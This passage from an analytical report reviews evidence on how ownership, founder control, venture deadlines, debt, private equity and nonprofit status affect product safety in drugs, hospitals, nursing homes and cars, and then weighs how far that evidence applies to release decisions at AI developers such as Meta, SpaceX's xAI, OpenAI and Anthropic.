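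Companies whose leaders were one standard deviation more liberal than average had 1.10 fewer serious recalls a year. That is about a third of the average, which was roughly 3.3 a year if all 88 companies were in the data throughout. But the more liberal leaders also took 22 days longer to start a recall.

Companies with more liberal leaders may have had fewer and slower recalls because they were reluctant to recall products. But these companies also had fewer reports of harm linked to product quality, which partly explained their lower number of recalls. Companies with politically mixed leaders had few recalls and made them quickly.

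Political donations are a rough guide to what executives believe, and liberal executives may choose to work at different kinds of companies. The study also doesn't compare forms of ownership, so it can't show whether the owner or the manager matters more. But the 22-day difference is close to the 26 days associated with two more percentage points of stock, which suggests that the choice of executives can matter about as much as a sizeable change in their shareholdings.

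This matters especially under founder control, because shareholders can't replace a careless founder. Founder control may therefore widen the gap between the safest and least safe companies more than it changes the average. The results for mixed teams also suggest that a founder who can overrule everyone may lose the benefit of executives who disagree.

### Who could stop a release at Meta or SpaceX?

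Musk's Class B shares let him elect most of SpaceX's board, and his 82% of all the votes lets him elect the rest. *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* (Wang, 2026) reported before the listing that he is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the nine-member board. In a letter described by *Fortune*, pension funds point out that only the Class B shareholders can remove him from these positions, so his removal would require his own vote.

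SpaceX's directors could in principle tell Musk to delay a model from xAI, but they couldn't dismiss him if he ignored them, and he could replace most of them. Nobody inside the company has the authority to stop a release that Musk is determined to make, though a court or regulator might stop it, or enough engineers could refuse to work on it. This doesn't show whether xAI has released its models carefully.

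Meta's board has somewhat more formal power. Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, with 56% to 61% of the votes. The company considers 11 of its 12 directors independent, and the board says it oversees Meta's work on frontier models. The directors could forbid a release or dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them. Their power to stop him therefore depends mostly on persuading him, or on embarrassing him by resigning. Anthropic's co-founders can't replace directors so easily, because their 50.1% of the votes doesn't let them elect most of the board.

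Giving shareholders other than Zuckerberg more power might not make Meta more careful, since few of their votes in May 2026 were for closer scrutiny of its work on AI. *Meta AGM Results*, by corpgov, reports that a proposal to end the unequal voting rights received 26.5% of the votes, one for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI received 10.2%, and one on data protection and AI chatbots received 6.6%. If Zuckerberg cast 61% of the votes and opposed all three, the proposals received about two-thirds, a quarter and a sixth of the remaining 39%, respectively.

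## Venture funding, deadlines and debt

A founder with most of the votes can ignore impatient shareholders, but the company can still run out of money. A company that must raise money or make a payment by a certain date has a reason to hurry, whoever controls it. Young companies face such dates because of how venture funds work, and indebted companies face them because lenders expect interest on time.

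### The dates that venture money creates

A venture fund usually lasts about ten years. Its managers collect money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, and spend the first few years buying stakes in young companies. They must then sell those stakes and return the proceeds, although many funds can extend the deadline by a year or two. Managers who buy into a company in the fund's fourth year therefore want a sale or a stock market listing within about six years, even if the company would be worth more in twelve. They also start raising their next fund long before the old one ends, and want some successes to show by then.

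The company's own deadline comes much sooner. Suppose a startup has $18 million and spends $1 million a month more than it earns. Its money will run out in 18 months, a period investors call its runway. Negotiating the next investment may take six months, so by month 12 the startup needs something to show, such as a working product or good trial results. If it spends four extra months on tests, it will start negotiating with only two months of cash left. Investors who know this can demand a much larger share of the company or decline to invest.

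The patient owner in the earlier example waited because a delay cost $50 million, while early release had an expected cost of $80 million. Suppose the delay also carried a 10% chance that the company would fail to raise money and close, destroying another $500 million of value. Waiting would then have an expected cost of $100 million, and the same owner would release early. This isn't short-termism, because the company has to survive to earn any long-term value. A startup could therefore afford to stop and investigate a fault found just after it raised money, but might not be able to if the same fault turned up a year later.

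### Drugs that advance on weak results

Researchers can test whether young companies behave like this by studying drug companies, which regulators require to follow the same steps. Phase I trials mainly check whether a drug is safe enough to study further, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on a large group of patients. A company can stop after any phase, so researchers can see which companies continue with a weak drug.

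Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with young ones that had not yet developed a successful drug. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. The young companies apparently went ahead with drugs that an established company would have dropped.

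The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves, so a rush to impress investors before the money ran out doesn't explain it. Guedj and Scharfstein blame managers who were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug. An established company can drop one drug and move the staff to another, but a young company may have nothing else to work on. If it has plenty of money, nobody forces its managers to stop. All the companies in the sample were listed, so the study offers little evidence about how venture funds behave before a company lists.

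Large drug companies sometimes hurry too. They often license drugs from smaller companies, which means buying the right to develop and sell them. *Rushed Innovation* (Hermosilla, 2021) found that large companies licensed more drugs in the year after one of their own failed in Phase III, which leaves a gap in future sales, although such deals normally take long planning. These drugs' chance of reaching the market was about 10% lower than that of drugs licensed in normal conditions, according to ACRP's *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020), in which Hermosilla summarises the work.

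*A breath of fresh air* (2009) points out that researchers disagree about whether licensed drugs do worse than drugs a company develops itself. That dispute doesn't affect Hermosilla's result much, because both groups of drugs he compared were licensed. A more serious worry is that the best drugs may already have had buyers, leaving a company in a hurry with a poorer choice. Hermosilla suggests that rushed buyers examined the drugs less thoroughly or left details of the contracts unsettled. In Pharmaceutical Executive (2020), he adds that companies often reward research managers for activity, such as the number of drugs in development, because success is rare. A manager who has just lost a drug can restore that number quickly by licensing another.

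Neither study measured harm to patients after a drug went on sale. Most of the drugs that shouldn't have advanced failed in later trials, to the detriment of shareholders and the patients who took part. But the studies show that managers under pressure lower their standards for advancing a drug. In an industry without compulsory trials, more products that shouldn't have advanced might reach the public.

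### Deadlines at a regulator with no shareholders

If deadlines cause haste, they should do so even without investors. The FDA's reviews of new drugs provide a test. For two decades before 1992, the agency faced no time limits, and companies and patients complained about the delays. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees in return for quicker decisions. The agency had to review most drugs within 12 months, shortened to 10 in 1997, and the most urgent ones within six. If it missed too many deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

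Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, showed that the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. They estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it had not yet approved it. For urgent drugs, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell sharply after the deadline. Before 1992, there was no similar pattern in the sixth month. Approvals of other drugs bunched in the twelfth month until 1997 and in the tenth month afterwards.

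It is harder to say whether the rush made drugs more dangerous. Carpenter first studied this in 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, by counting drugs that the FDA later withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, its most serious label warning. They reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction a few months later. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the threefold difference a lot.

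The 2012 study used 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the urgency of the review, how many similar drugs already existed and how many earlier approvals the company had. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn on safety grounds. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the review suffered most in its final stage, when officials decide what the label will tell doctors about the risks. A drug approved at the deadline has had more time in review than one approved early, so a short review can't be the whole explanation.

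FDA officials never accepted the result. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, objected in 2008 that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The share was only 28% in Carpenter's corrected figures, so the two sides evidently weren't counting in the same way. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reanalysed the 2012 data. They removed what they considered errors, made further adjustments, and found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a reputation to defend, but the small number of unsafe drugs makes the objection plausible. The evidence that deadlines change the timing of decisions is much stronger than the evidence that they make drugs less safe.

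Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) avoided this dispute in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* by studying dates not set by law. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved nearly 19% of drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. In America they rose in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while in Asia they rose in the week before Lunar New Year but not before Thanksgiving. Officials seemed to be finishing pending work before a break.

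Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The American estimate falls just short of statistical significance when drugs are compared with others for the same disease approved in the same year, but the European estimate is comfortably significant. December drugs also had more reports in years when regulators approved an unusually large share of their drugs in that month. The American result held after adjusting for how widely patients used each drug, which Kim's study of drug recalls did not do. Cohen and colleagues also looked for evidence that companies were submitting their riskiest drugs at times that would lead to a December decision, and found none.

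One estimate is that rushed drug reviews lead to at least 1,400 deaths a year. It assumes 77 drugs are approved each December, each with about 1,200 reports of side effects. An extra 20% is about 18,500 reports, of which 7.6% involve a death. But a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death, so the true number could be far lower. Faster reviews may also save some patients by getting useful drugs to them sooner.

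Officials at drug regulators earn no return on approvals, yet Cohen and colleagues suggest that they lean towards approving drugs because politicians and the press count approvals, while the harm from a bad decision appears years later, if at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts a similar bias in any organisation that rewards what it can count. A company that removed its impatient investors would therefore still rush releases if its managers kept setting launch dates and judging one another by them.

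### Uber's self-driving car

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The official investigation supports a narrower conclusion than the one many people have since drawn, that the crash shows how investor pressure harms safety.

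The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. When the software finally registered an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent sudden stops after false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

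An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to keep them attentive, and traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. The self-driving unit had no safety manager or formal safety plan.

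The explanations that blamed investors or a deadline came from the press, and the NTSB listed neither among the causes. Days after the crash, the *New York Times* reported that Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles without a human taking over. It also reported that staff were preparing a demonstration ride for the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and hoped to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. *Business Insider* later described managers who wanted that ride to be smooth and feared that Khosrowshahi would close their expensive unit. Uber was also preparing for its May 2019 stock market listing, and some commentators concluded that investors had caused the hurry.

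If the press reports are right, the most immediate pressure was an internal deadline for managers to impress their boss. Khosrowshahi may have doubted the unit's value partly because investors did, but nobody has shown that this led anyone to remove the second operator or delay braking. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had billions of dollars in cash and could have afforded both all along, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for their absence.

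### Debt and recalls

A company in debt must pay interest on fixed dates. If it misses a payment, its lenders can demand all their money back and may take control of the company. So when sales fall, it must cut other spending to pay them, and inspections or maintenance can be easy to cut because customers won't notice at once.

Debt can also make owners careless when cash is plentiful, because part of any large loss falls on others. Suppose the company in the earlier example is worth $5 billion. Without debt, its owners prefer to wait rather than risk the $4 billion loss. If the company owes lenders $3 billion, the owners' stake is worth $2 billion, which is the most they can lose. A 2% chance of losing it has an expected cost of $40 million, less than the $50 million cost of waiting, so they release early. Lenders and injured customers would bear the other $2 billion of the loss.

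Jensen and others argue, by contrast, that debt improves management, because executives who must pay interest every quarter can't waste money on pet projects. If careless operations are one form of waste, debt might make products safer.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with higher leverage, or a greater risk of bankruptcy, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more serious. A poorly run company might have both large debts and bad products, so the researchers used two events that suddenly reduced cash flow across whole industries and that individual companies hadn't caused. They also found more recalls among companies that had more debt due when the financial crisis began. Those companies could hardly have foreseen, when they borrowed,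 that credit would become scarce just as they had to repay.

Greater honesty about faults is unlikely to explain the extra recalls, either here or among companies straining to reach earnings targets. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, a later comparison of China and the United States, describes underinvestment as the likely mechanism, with indebted companies spending too little on things that would pay off later. The recall findings are some of the best evidence that financial pressure affects the safety of products, not just of workplaces. They apply to companies in many industries, regardless of who owns them.

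### Hospitals and restaurants after a buyout

Private equity firms typically load the hospitals they buy with debt and plan to sell them within three to seven years. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 American hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 others, matching each bought hospital with up to eight of similar size, in the same region and with the same type of ownership. It used insurance claims from Medicare, the government programme that mainly covers people over 65, for 4.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2019.

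They counted complications that patients developed in hospital and good care can usually prevent, such as falls and infections. After a buyout, these rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals, or by 4.6 per 10,000 stays. Falls rose by 27.3%. Infections from central lines, tubes placed in large veins, rose by 37.7% even though the hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer lines. Infections after certain operations doubled, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000, but there were too few operations to rule out chance.

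Sicker patients don't seem to explain the increase, since patients after a buyout were slightly younger and less likely to be poor. The hospitals also transferred more patients to other hospitals, which may be why deaths in hospital fell slightly. By 30 days after discharge, there was no difference in deaths.

A later study by some of the same researchers did find that emergency department deaths rose after a buyout, by 13%, or seven more per 10,000 visits, according to AJMC's *Private Equity Oversight Gaps Threaten Patient Safety, ACP Warns* (2026). The hospitals had cut spending on emergency department salaries by 18% and their total full-time staff by 11.6%, compared with similar hospitals. Fewer nurses could mean more falls and infections, so staff cuts probably explain part of the harm.

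These studies can't separate the harm caused by debt from the harm caused by owners who wanted to sell soon. But debt can be a danger in itself, because a hospital that goes bankrupt may close and leave patients with nowhere nearby to go. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites research in which private equity ownership made bankruptcy ten times as likely, and counts 34 bankruptcies among health care businesses with such owners in 2023.

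Buyouts had the opposite effect on restaurants. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein, 2016) reports that health violations fell by 25% over the four years after a private equity firm bought a chain, relative to competing restaurants in the same neighbourhood. Most of the improvement was in the violations most likely to make customers ill, such as storing food at the wrong temperature. An earlier draft (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) used every surprise inspection in Florida from 2002 to 2012. Private equity firms bought 94 chains with about 3,700 restaurants there.

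Private equity firms seem to have improved the restaurant chains they bought, rather than simply picking chains that were already improving. Bernstein and Sheen compared restaurants that chains owned directly with those that the same chains licensed to independent franchisees, who use the same name and menu but take few orders from head office. Both kinds had followed similar trends before the buyout, but afterwards the restaurants that the chain owned improved much more. They did so with slightly fewer employees and lower menu prices. Chains improved most when the partners in charge of the deal had experience of running businesses, especially restaurants.

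The contrast between hospitals and restaurants may exist because restaurants have a stronger financial reason to be careful. A dirty restaurant can lose customers and fail its next surprise inspection. Bernstein and Sheen found that restaurants with more violations had worse customer reviews and were more likely to close. A patient arriving by ambulance can't compare hospitals by their infection rates. Medicare does pay hospitals less if they have too many preventable complications, but the penalty evidently didn't outweigh the savings from cutting staff. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw's finding that workplace injuries fell after buyouts fits this explanation, since injuries cost employers money.

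The amount of debt may also matter. Bernstein and Sheen contrast their result with that of a 2011 study by Matsa, which found that companies that took on heavy debt seemed to let product quality decline. They suggest that more recent buyouts have worked differently and used different amounts of debt. If so, the effect of a buyout on safety might depend on whether the benefit of an experienced owner outweighs the harm of a large debt.

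Researchers at the Wharton School and Indiana University are studying how private equity affects makers of medical devices and other medical technology, which, unlike hospitals and restaurants, sell products that can be recalled. Gupta, Sastry and Rogers note in *The Impact of Private Equity Ownership on Medical Technologies* that 63% of private equity investments in health care involve devices, drugs or biotechnology, although most research has dealt with hospitals and other care providers. They plan to compare companies before and after a buyout with similar companies that were not bought out. They describe this as, to their knowledge, the first causal evidence on product safety in the industry, but they have not yet reported results.

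### Do computing contracts act like debt?

Relative to their value, frontier AI developers have borrowed less than companies typically do in a private equity buyout, but many have promised to spend huge sums on computing power. They usually rent it from cloud companies, which want long contracts before they build new data centres. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the $20 billion in annual revenue he expected the company to be earning by the end of 2025. The total included $250 billion promised to Microsoft. Anthropic agreed the same month to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

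A contract to pay for computing power whether or not the developer uses it is much like a loan. The payments fall due even in bad years, and a developer that can't make them may have to sell itself or raise money on poor terms. But the payments alone don't make an early release more attractive, because a developer that owes $2 billion a month owes it whether it launches a model in June or in September. If it has plenty of cash, it should leave the payments out of the decision and compare the revenue it would lose by waiting with the harm that more tests might prevent.

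The contracts matter when cash is short. Suppose two developers would each lose $500 million in revenue by spending three more months on tests. After paying for computing, one has $5 billion to spare and the other has $300 million. The first can afford to wait, while the second must borrow, sell shares or launch. The indebted companies that Kini and colleagues studied were in a similar position to the second developer, because their debts fell due just as credit became scarce. A developer that depends on investors to pay its computing bills also needs, like a startup, something impressive to show before the money runs out.

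Computing commitments are also more flexible than most debt. Altman's total included firm contracts but also looser agreements, such as a letter of intent with the chip maker Nvidia. A developer might be able to rent unused capacity to others, at least while computing power is scarce. Some suppliers own shares in the developers they supply, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, so they may rather renegotiate a contract than ruin their customer. But if demand for AI fell, many developers would want to renegotiate at once, and spare capacity would be worth much less. The commitments would then be most like debt when developers had the least money for testing.

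## Nonprofit owners in health care and industry

A nonprofit hospital can owe its lenders as much as any other hospital, but it has no shareholders to pay. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this matters most when buyers can't judge what they are getting. Suppose a nursing home could save $1 million a year by putting too few nurses on night shifts, without residents' families ever finding out. The owners of a for-profit home could pay themselves the $1 million, but a nonprofit isn't allowed to distribute it. The people in charge of a nonprofit therefore have less to gain from cheating, which gives families some reason to trust them. Hansmann called the problem "contract failure" because buyers can't enforce a contract for quality they can't observe.

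A nonprofit's managers may still want the $1 million. They could use it to build a new wing or buy a rival home, then argue that they deserve higher salaries for running a larger organisation. If the board judges them by growth, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that they will neglect care that nobody measures, as they would in a company. A nonprofit that is losing money also has to cut spending.

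*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects that comparing only what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating leaves out what they could lose. Nonprofit managers own no shares that would fall in value after a scandal, so they may have less to lose as well as less to gain.

### Nursing homes and dialysis centres

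Nursing homes fit Hansmann's argument well, since many residents are too frail to complain or move out. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2009 review of 82 studies by Comondore and colleagues. All statistically significant measures of quality favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three.

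In Comondore and colleagues' pooled results, nonprofit nursing homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes. Pressure ulcers, which can develop when staff don't turn a bedridden resident often enough, were about 9% less common. Nonprofit homes also had fewer inspection violations and used physical restraints less, but chance could explain both differences. The researchers estimated that the United States would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all its nursing homes.

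Price might account for some of the gap. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes did worse in five of six quality categories, but they also charged about 10% less. Some families may have knowingly chosen a cheaper home with fewer staff, in which case they were not cheated.

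Prices matter less in American kidney dialysis because Medicare pays for most patients whoever owns the centre. In *Comparison of Mortality Between Private For-Profit and Private Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers*, Devereaux, Schünemann and colleagues (2002) found eight studies that compared death rates, with data from 1973 to 1997. They based their main estimate on four of the studies to avoid counting the same patients twice. The risk of death was 8% higher at for-profit centres (margin of error 4% to 13%). If 22 of every 100 patients at a nonprofit centre died each year, about 24 would die at a for-profit one. Devereaux and colleagues estimated about 2,500 extra deaths a year in total.

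They chose carefully which differences between centres to adjust for. A fair comparison adjusts for patients' age and other illnesses but not for the number of nurses, because employing fewer nurses may be how a for-profit owner causes deaths. Only one of the eight studies pointed towards lower mortality at for-profit centres. It compared free-standing for-profit centres with nonprofit centres inside hospitals, which may treat sicker patients.

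A newer review, *Mortality at For-Profit Versus Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers* (2021), pooled nine studies published since 2001 and reached almost the same result. The odds of death were 7% higher at for-profit centres, or about 3,800 extra deaths a year by its estimate. That is more deaths than the 2002 estimate, despite the slightly smaller percentage, presumably because more Americans now need dialysis.

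### Do nonprofits get healthier patients?

Selection could explain a gap as small as 7% or 8% if for-profit centres receive patients who were already in worse health. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* examined about 400,000 American dialysis patients. Those at nonprofit centres went into hospital 4% less often after adjustment for age, race, sex and years on dialysis. The difference disappeared once the researchers also adjusted for region, how long the centre had been under the same owner, and whether a kidney specialist had treated the patient before dialysis began. The centre can't have influenced that earlier treatment, so adjusting for it is fair. This result concerns hospital stays, not deaths, but it suggests that the usual adjustments for age and illness miss something important.

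Two American studies of nursing homes used distance to account for the possibility that nonprofit and for-profit homes attract different kinds of residents. Families tend to choose a home nearby, so a person who lives closer to a nonprofit home than to a for-profit one is more likely to enter it. A comparison based on distance is almost as good as assigning residents by lottery, provided that people who live near nonprofit homes are no healthier than others to begin with. According to Ronald and colleagues, both studies found that for-profit homes sent more residents to hospital, and one found that their residents did worse on mobility, pain and daily functioning.

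Ronald and colleagues also describe a study of 952 for-profit homes in California, in which the most profitable quarter had more serious violations than the rest. This comparison includes only for-profit homes, so differences between for-profit and nonprofit homes can't explain the result. The result fits the idea that some of the profit came from cutting care.

Competition can make nonprofit and for-profit homes more alike. Ronald and colleagues report that some nonprofits in mostly for-profit markets focus more on revenue, while for-profit homes tend to be better in regions where nonprofit or public homes dominate. Comparing neighbouring homes would then understate the effect of ownership, because each home has adapted to the others.

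Comparisons of hospitals are less consistent. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofit ones. But *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals were slightly less likely to die during their first stay (6.26% against 6.53%), though more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Nonprofit hospitals are more often large teaching hospitals, which makes it hard to know what to adjust for.

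### Hospitals that became for-profit

Conversions allow a better comparison because researchers can follow the same hospital under different owners, as they did with coal mines. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 was a partial conversion, but researchers have had hundreds of hospital conversions to study.

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, identified 180 American hospitals that changed from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit between 1984 and 1995, and 148 that changed the other way. They expected new for-profit owners to spend on things patients notice, such as pleasant rooms and good food, and to save on things they don't, such as tests and planning for care after discharge. A death in hospital attracts attention, but few people connect a death eight months later with a test the hospital skipped.

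They then followed elderly patients who had answered a national health survey before they were admitted. The survey recorded details such as whether patients could bathe or walk across a room without help, so the researchers could adjust for frailty better than hospital records allow. Among patients admitted one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, the chance of dying within a year was nine percentage points higher than at the same hospital five or more years before the change. By the third year, the increase had disappeared. When the researchers adjusted for differences between areas instead of between individual hospitals, the increase was 12 points, and five points remained after three years.

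Deaths had not been rising before the conversions, so the later increase didn't just continue an earlier trend. Employment fell furthest one to two years after conversion, when deaths peaked, and then partly recovered. Wages fell more sharply than employment in the year of conversion, which suggests the hospitals had lost their most skilled staff. Picone and colleagues think the new managers cut too deeply, saw the results and eased the cuts.

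Hospitals that changed from for-profit to nonprofit or government ownership had no similar increase in deaths, which makes it less likely that the disruption of a takeover alone caused the increase.

Joynt, Orav and Jha reached a much more reassuring conclusion in 2014. They compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with hospitals of similar size and teaching status in the same markets. According to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*, profit margins rose by 2.2% at the converted hospitals and 0.4% at the others, but there was no meaningful difference in mortality or in how well they followed recommended treatment. The converted hospitals also didn't treat a smaller share of poor or disabled Medicare patients.

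### Why the two studies disagree

Joynt, Orav and Jha compared the two years before a conversion with the two years after it, according to *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Their study therefore covers the period when Picone and colleagues found the most harm.

Chance is a more plausible explanation. Only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions in the earlier study took place one to two years after a hospital became for-profit. An increase of nine percentage points among 200 patients is about 18 deaths, and the margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 17 points. The later study had data on 1.8 million patients at converted hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive, and an increase of nine points would almost certainly have shown up in it. The effect in the 1980s and 1990s may have been real but much smaller than estimated.

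The studies may also have counted different deaths. Picone and colleagues found a clear increase only in deaths within a year of admission, and the increase within 30 days could have been chance. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) found that conversion to for-profit ownership did not affect deaths in hospital, but more patients developed pneumonia as a complication. A hospital can therefore look safe on the measure outsiders watch most closely while its care gets worse in other ways.

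Joynt, Orav and Jha point to greater scrutiny. By the 2000s, the federal government was publishing hospitals' quality figures through its Hospital Compare programme, and patient and employer groups were paying attention to them. If buyers can see quality, Hansmann's argument no longer applies, and a for-profit owner has a reason to maintain quality. This resembles the finding that injuries at listed companies rose when local newspapers closed.

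Published figures evidently don't prevent all the harm, though. Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Privatization*, studied 258 American government hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. Profits and revenue per patient rose, employment fell, and more elderly patients died. They estimate that by the end of the period the privatisations were causing about 920 additional deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million, roughly $750,000 per death.

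The privatised hospitals had been losing money, with an average margin of minus 4%, so some might have closed if they had stayed public. Duggan and colleagues point out that privatisations don't happen at random, but these hospitals had been following the same trends as other public hospitals until they were privatised. A private operator can also be a nonprofit, so shareholders may not be responsible for all the additional deaths.

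*The effect of health-care privatisation on the quality of care* (Goodair and Reeves, 2024) describes a study of German public hospitals in which 66 became for-profit and 22 became nonprofit. Staffing fell after privatisation, particularly at the hospitals that became for-profit. But none of the eight studies of conversions in the review measured patients' health afterwards.

Evidence from other kinds of care is also mixed. Ronald and colleagues report that some measures of quality declined after American and Swedish nursing homes became for-profit. American homes that became nonprofit improved, but the improvement began before the change, so the new owner can't have caused all of it. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* followed 429 agencies that send nurses to patients' homes. Sixty of these agencies changed from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit. Three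 years after a change of owner, the agencies' quality ratings had risen by almost half a star, but their patients went into hospital just as often. The ratings depend partly on what agencies report about themselves, so the new owners may have improved the reports more than the care.

### Companies owned by foundations

In northern Europe, charitable foundations own some large manufacturers, usually because a founder left them the shares. Research on these companies in Denmark, much of it by the economist Steen Thomsen, has found that they borrow less, replace their chief executives less often and survive longer than comparable companies. These are signs of patience, although founders are more likely to set up a foundation for a company that is already doing well. The research has dealt mainly with finance, employment and survival, and doesn't appear to have compared these companies' recalls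 or injuries with those of other manufacturers.

A foundation with most of the votes can press managers for results as forcefully as any investor. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about 28% of the shares in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes, did so in 2025. The company replaced its chief executive after it fell behind an American rival in weight-loss drugs and its share price collapsed. The foundation then demanded a faster overhaul of the board than the directors wanted, and its own chairman took over as chairman of the company. None of this suggests that the company became less careful about safety.

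A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares in Bosch, the German engineering company, and receives most of the dividends, but it has no say in running the company. Nearly all the votes belong to a separate trust, whose partners have included former Bosch chief executives, so people close to management choose who runs the company.

Bosch supplied the engine control units and much of their software for the diesel cars that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. In 2019, prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision, nearly all of it to take away the company's profit. They found that since 2008 Bosch had delivered about 17 million control units to car makers, some with software that allowed illegal emissions. Bosch had already agreed in 2017 to pay $327.5 million to American owners of Volkswagen diesels, without admitting wrongdoing.

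Bosch had no outside shareholders demanding higher profits, and its main owner gave its share of the profits to charity, but this ownership structure didn't prevent the harm. Hansmann's argument doesn't imply that it would, because the argument is about sellers who cheat buyers. Volkswagen, the buyer, knew what the software did and wanted it, and the people who breathed the exhaust weren't Bosch's customers. Bosch's managers also had a commercial reason to keep a very large customer satisfied, regardless of who received the dividends.

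Nonprofit ownership most clearly improves staffing in services whose users can't judge the care or easily leave. It probably also prevents some injuries and deaths in those services, though selection may explain part of the difference between nonprofit and for-profit providers, and public information about quality may narrow it. A nonprofit owner has more reason than a shareholder to protect strangers only if its purpose includes them and it has enough votes to act on it. Studies of nurses and patients can't show whether such an owner would test a product for longer or recall it sooner.

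## How far the evidence applies to AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, compared AI with older industries in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), well before most of today's developers had a product to sell. They asked why drug companies don't rush dangerous medicines to market, since they also gain from being first. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability, industry standards and customers make established companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI.

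The findings on ownership from drugs, cars and devices would carry over to AI most directly if five premises held:

1. People outside the company can see when its product is defective.
2. The company pays for the harm its product causes.
3. A regulator sets a minimum standard of safety.
4. The company can withdraw a faulty product.
5. Who owns the company matters more than what its rivals are doing.

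The evidence is still useful if one of its premises doesn't hold for AI, but ownership may matter more or less than the evidence suggests. For example, if no regulator sets a minimum safety standard, owners have more freedom to choose how careful to be, so the differences between them could be larger in AI than in drugs.

### What outsiders can see

Nobody outside the developers can calculate a rate of harm for a chatbot that is similar to deaths per mile for cars. Anyone can work out the car rate because NHTSA has counted fatal crashes since 1975 and the government estimates how far Americans drive. For drugs, Kim's study of recalls relied on the FDA's reports of side effects.

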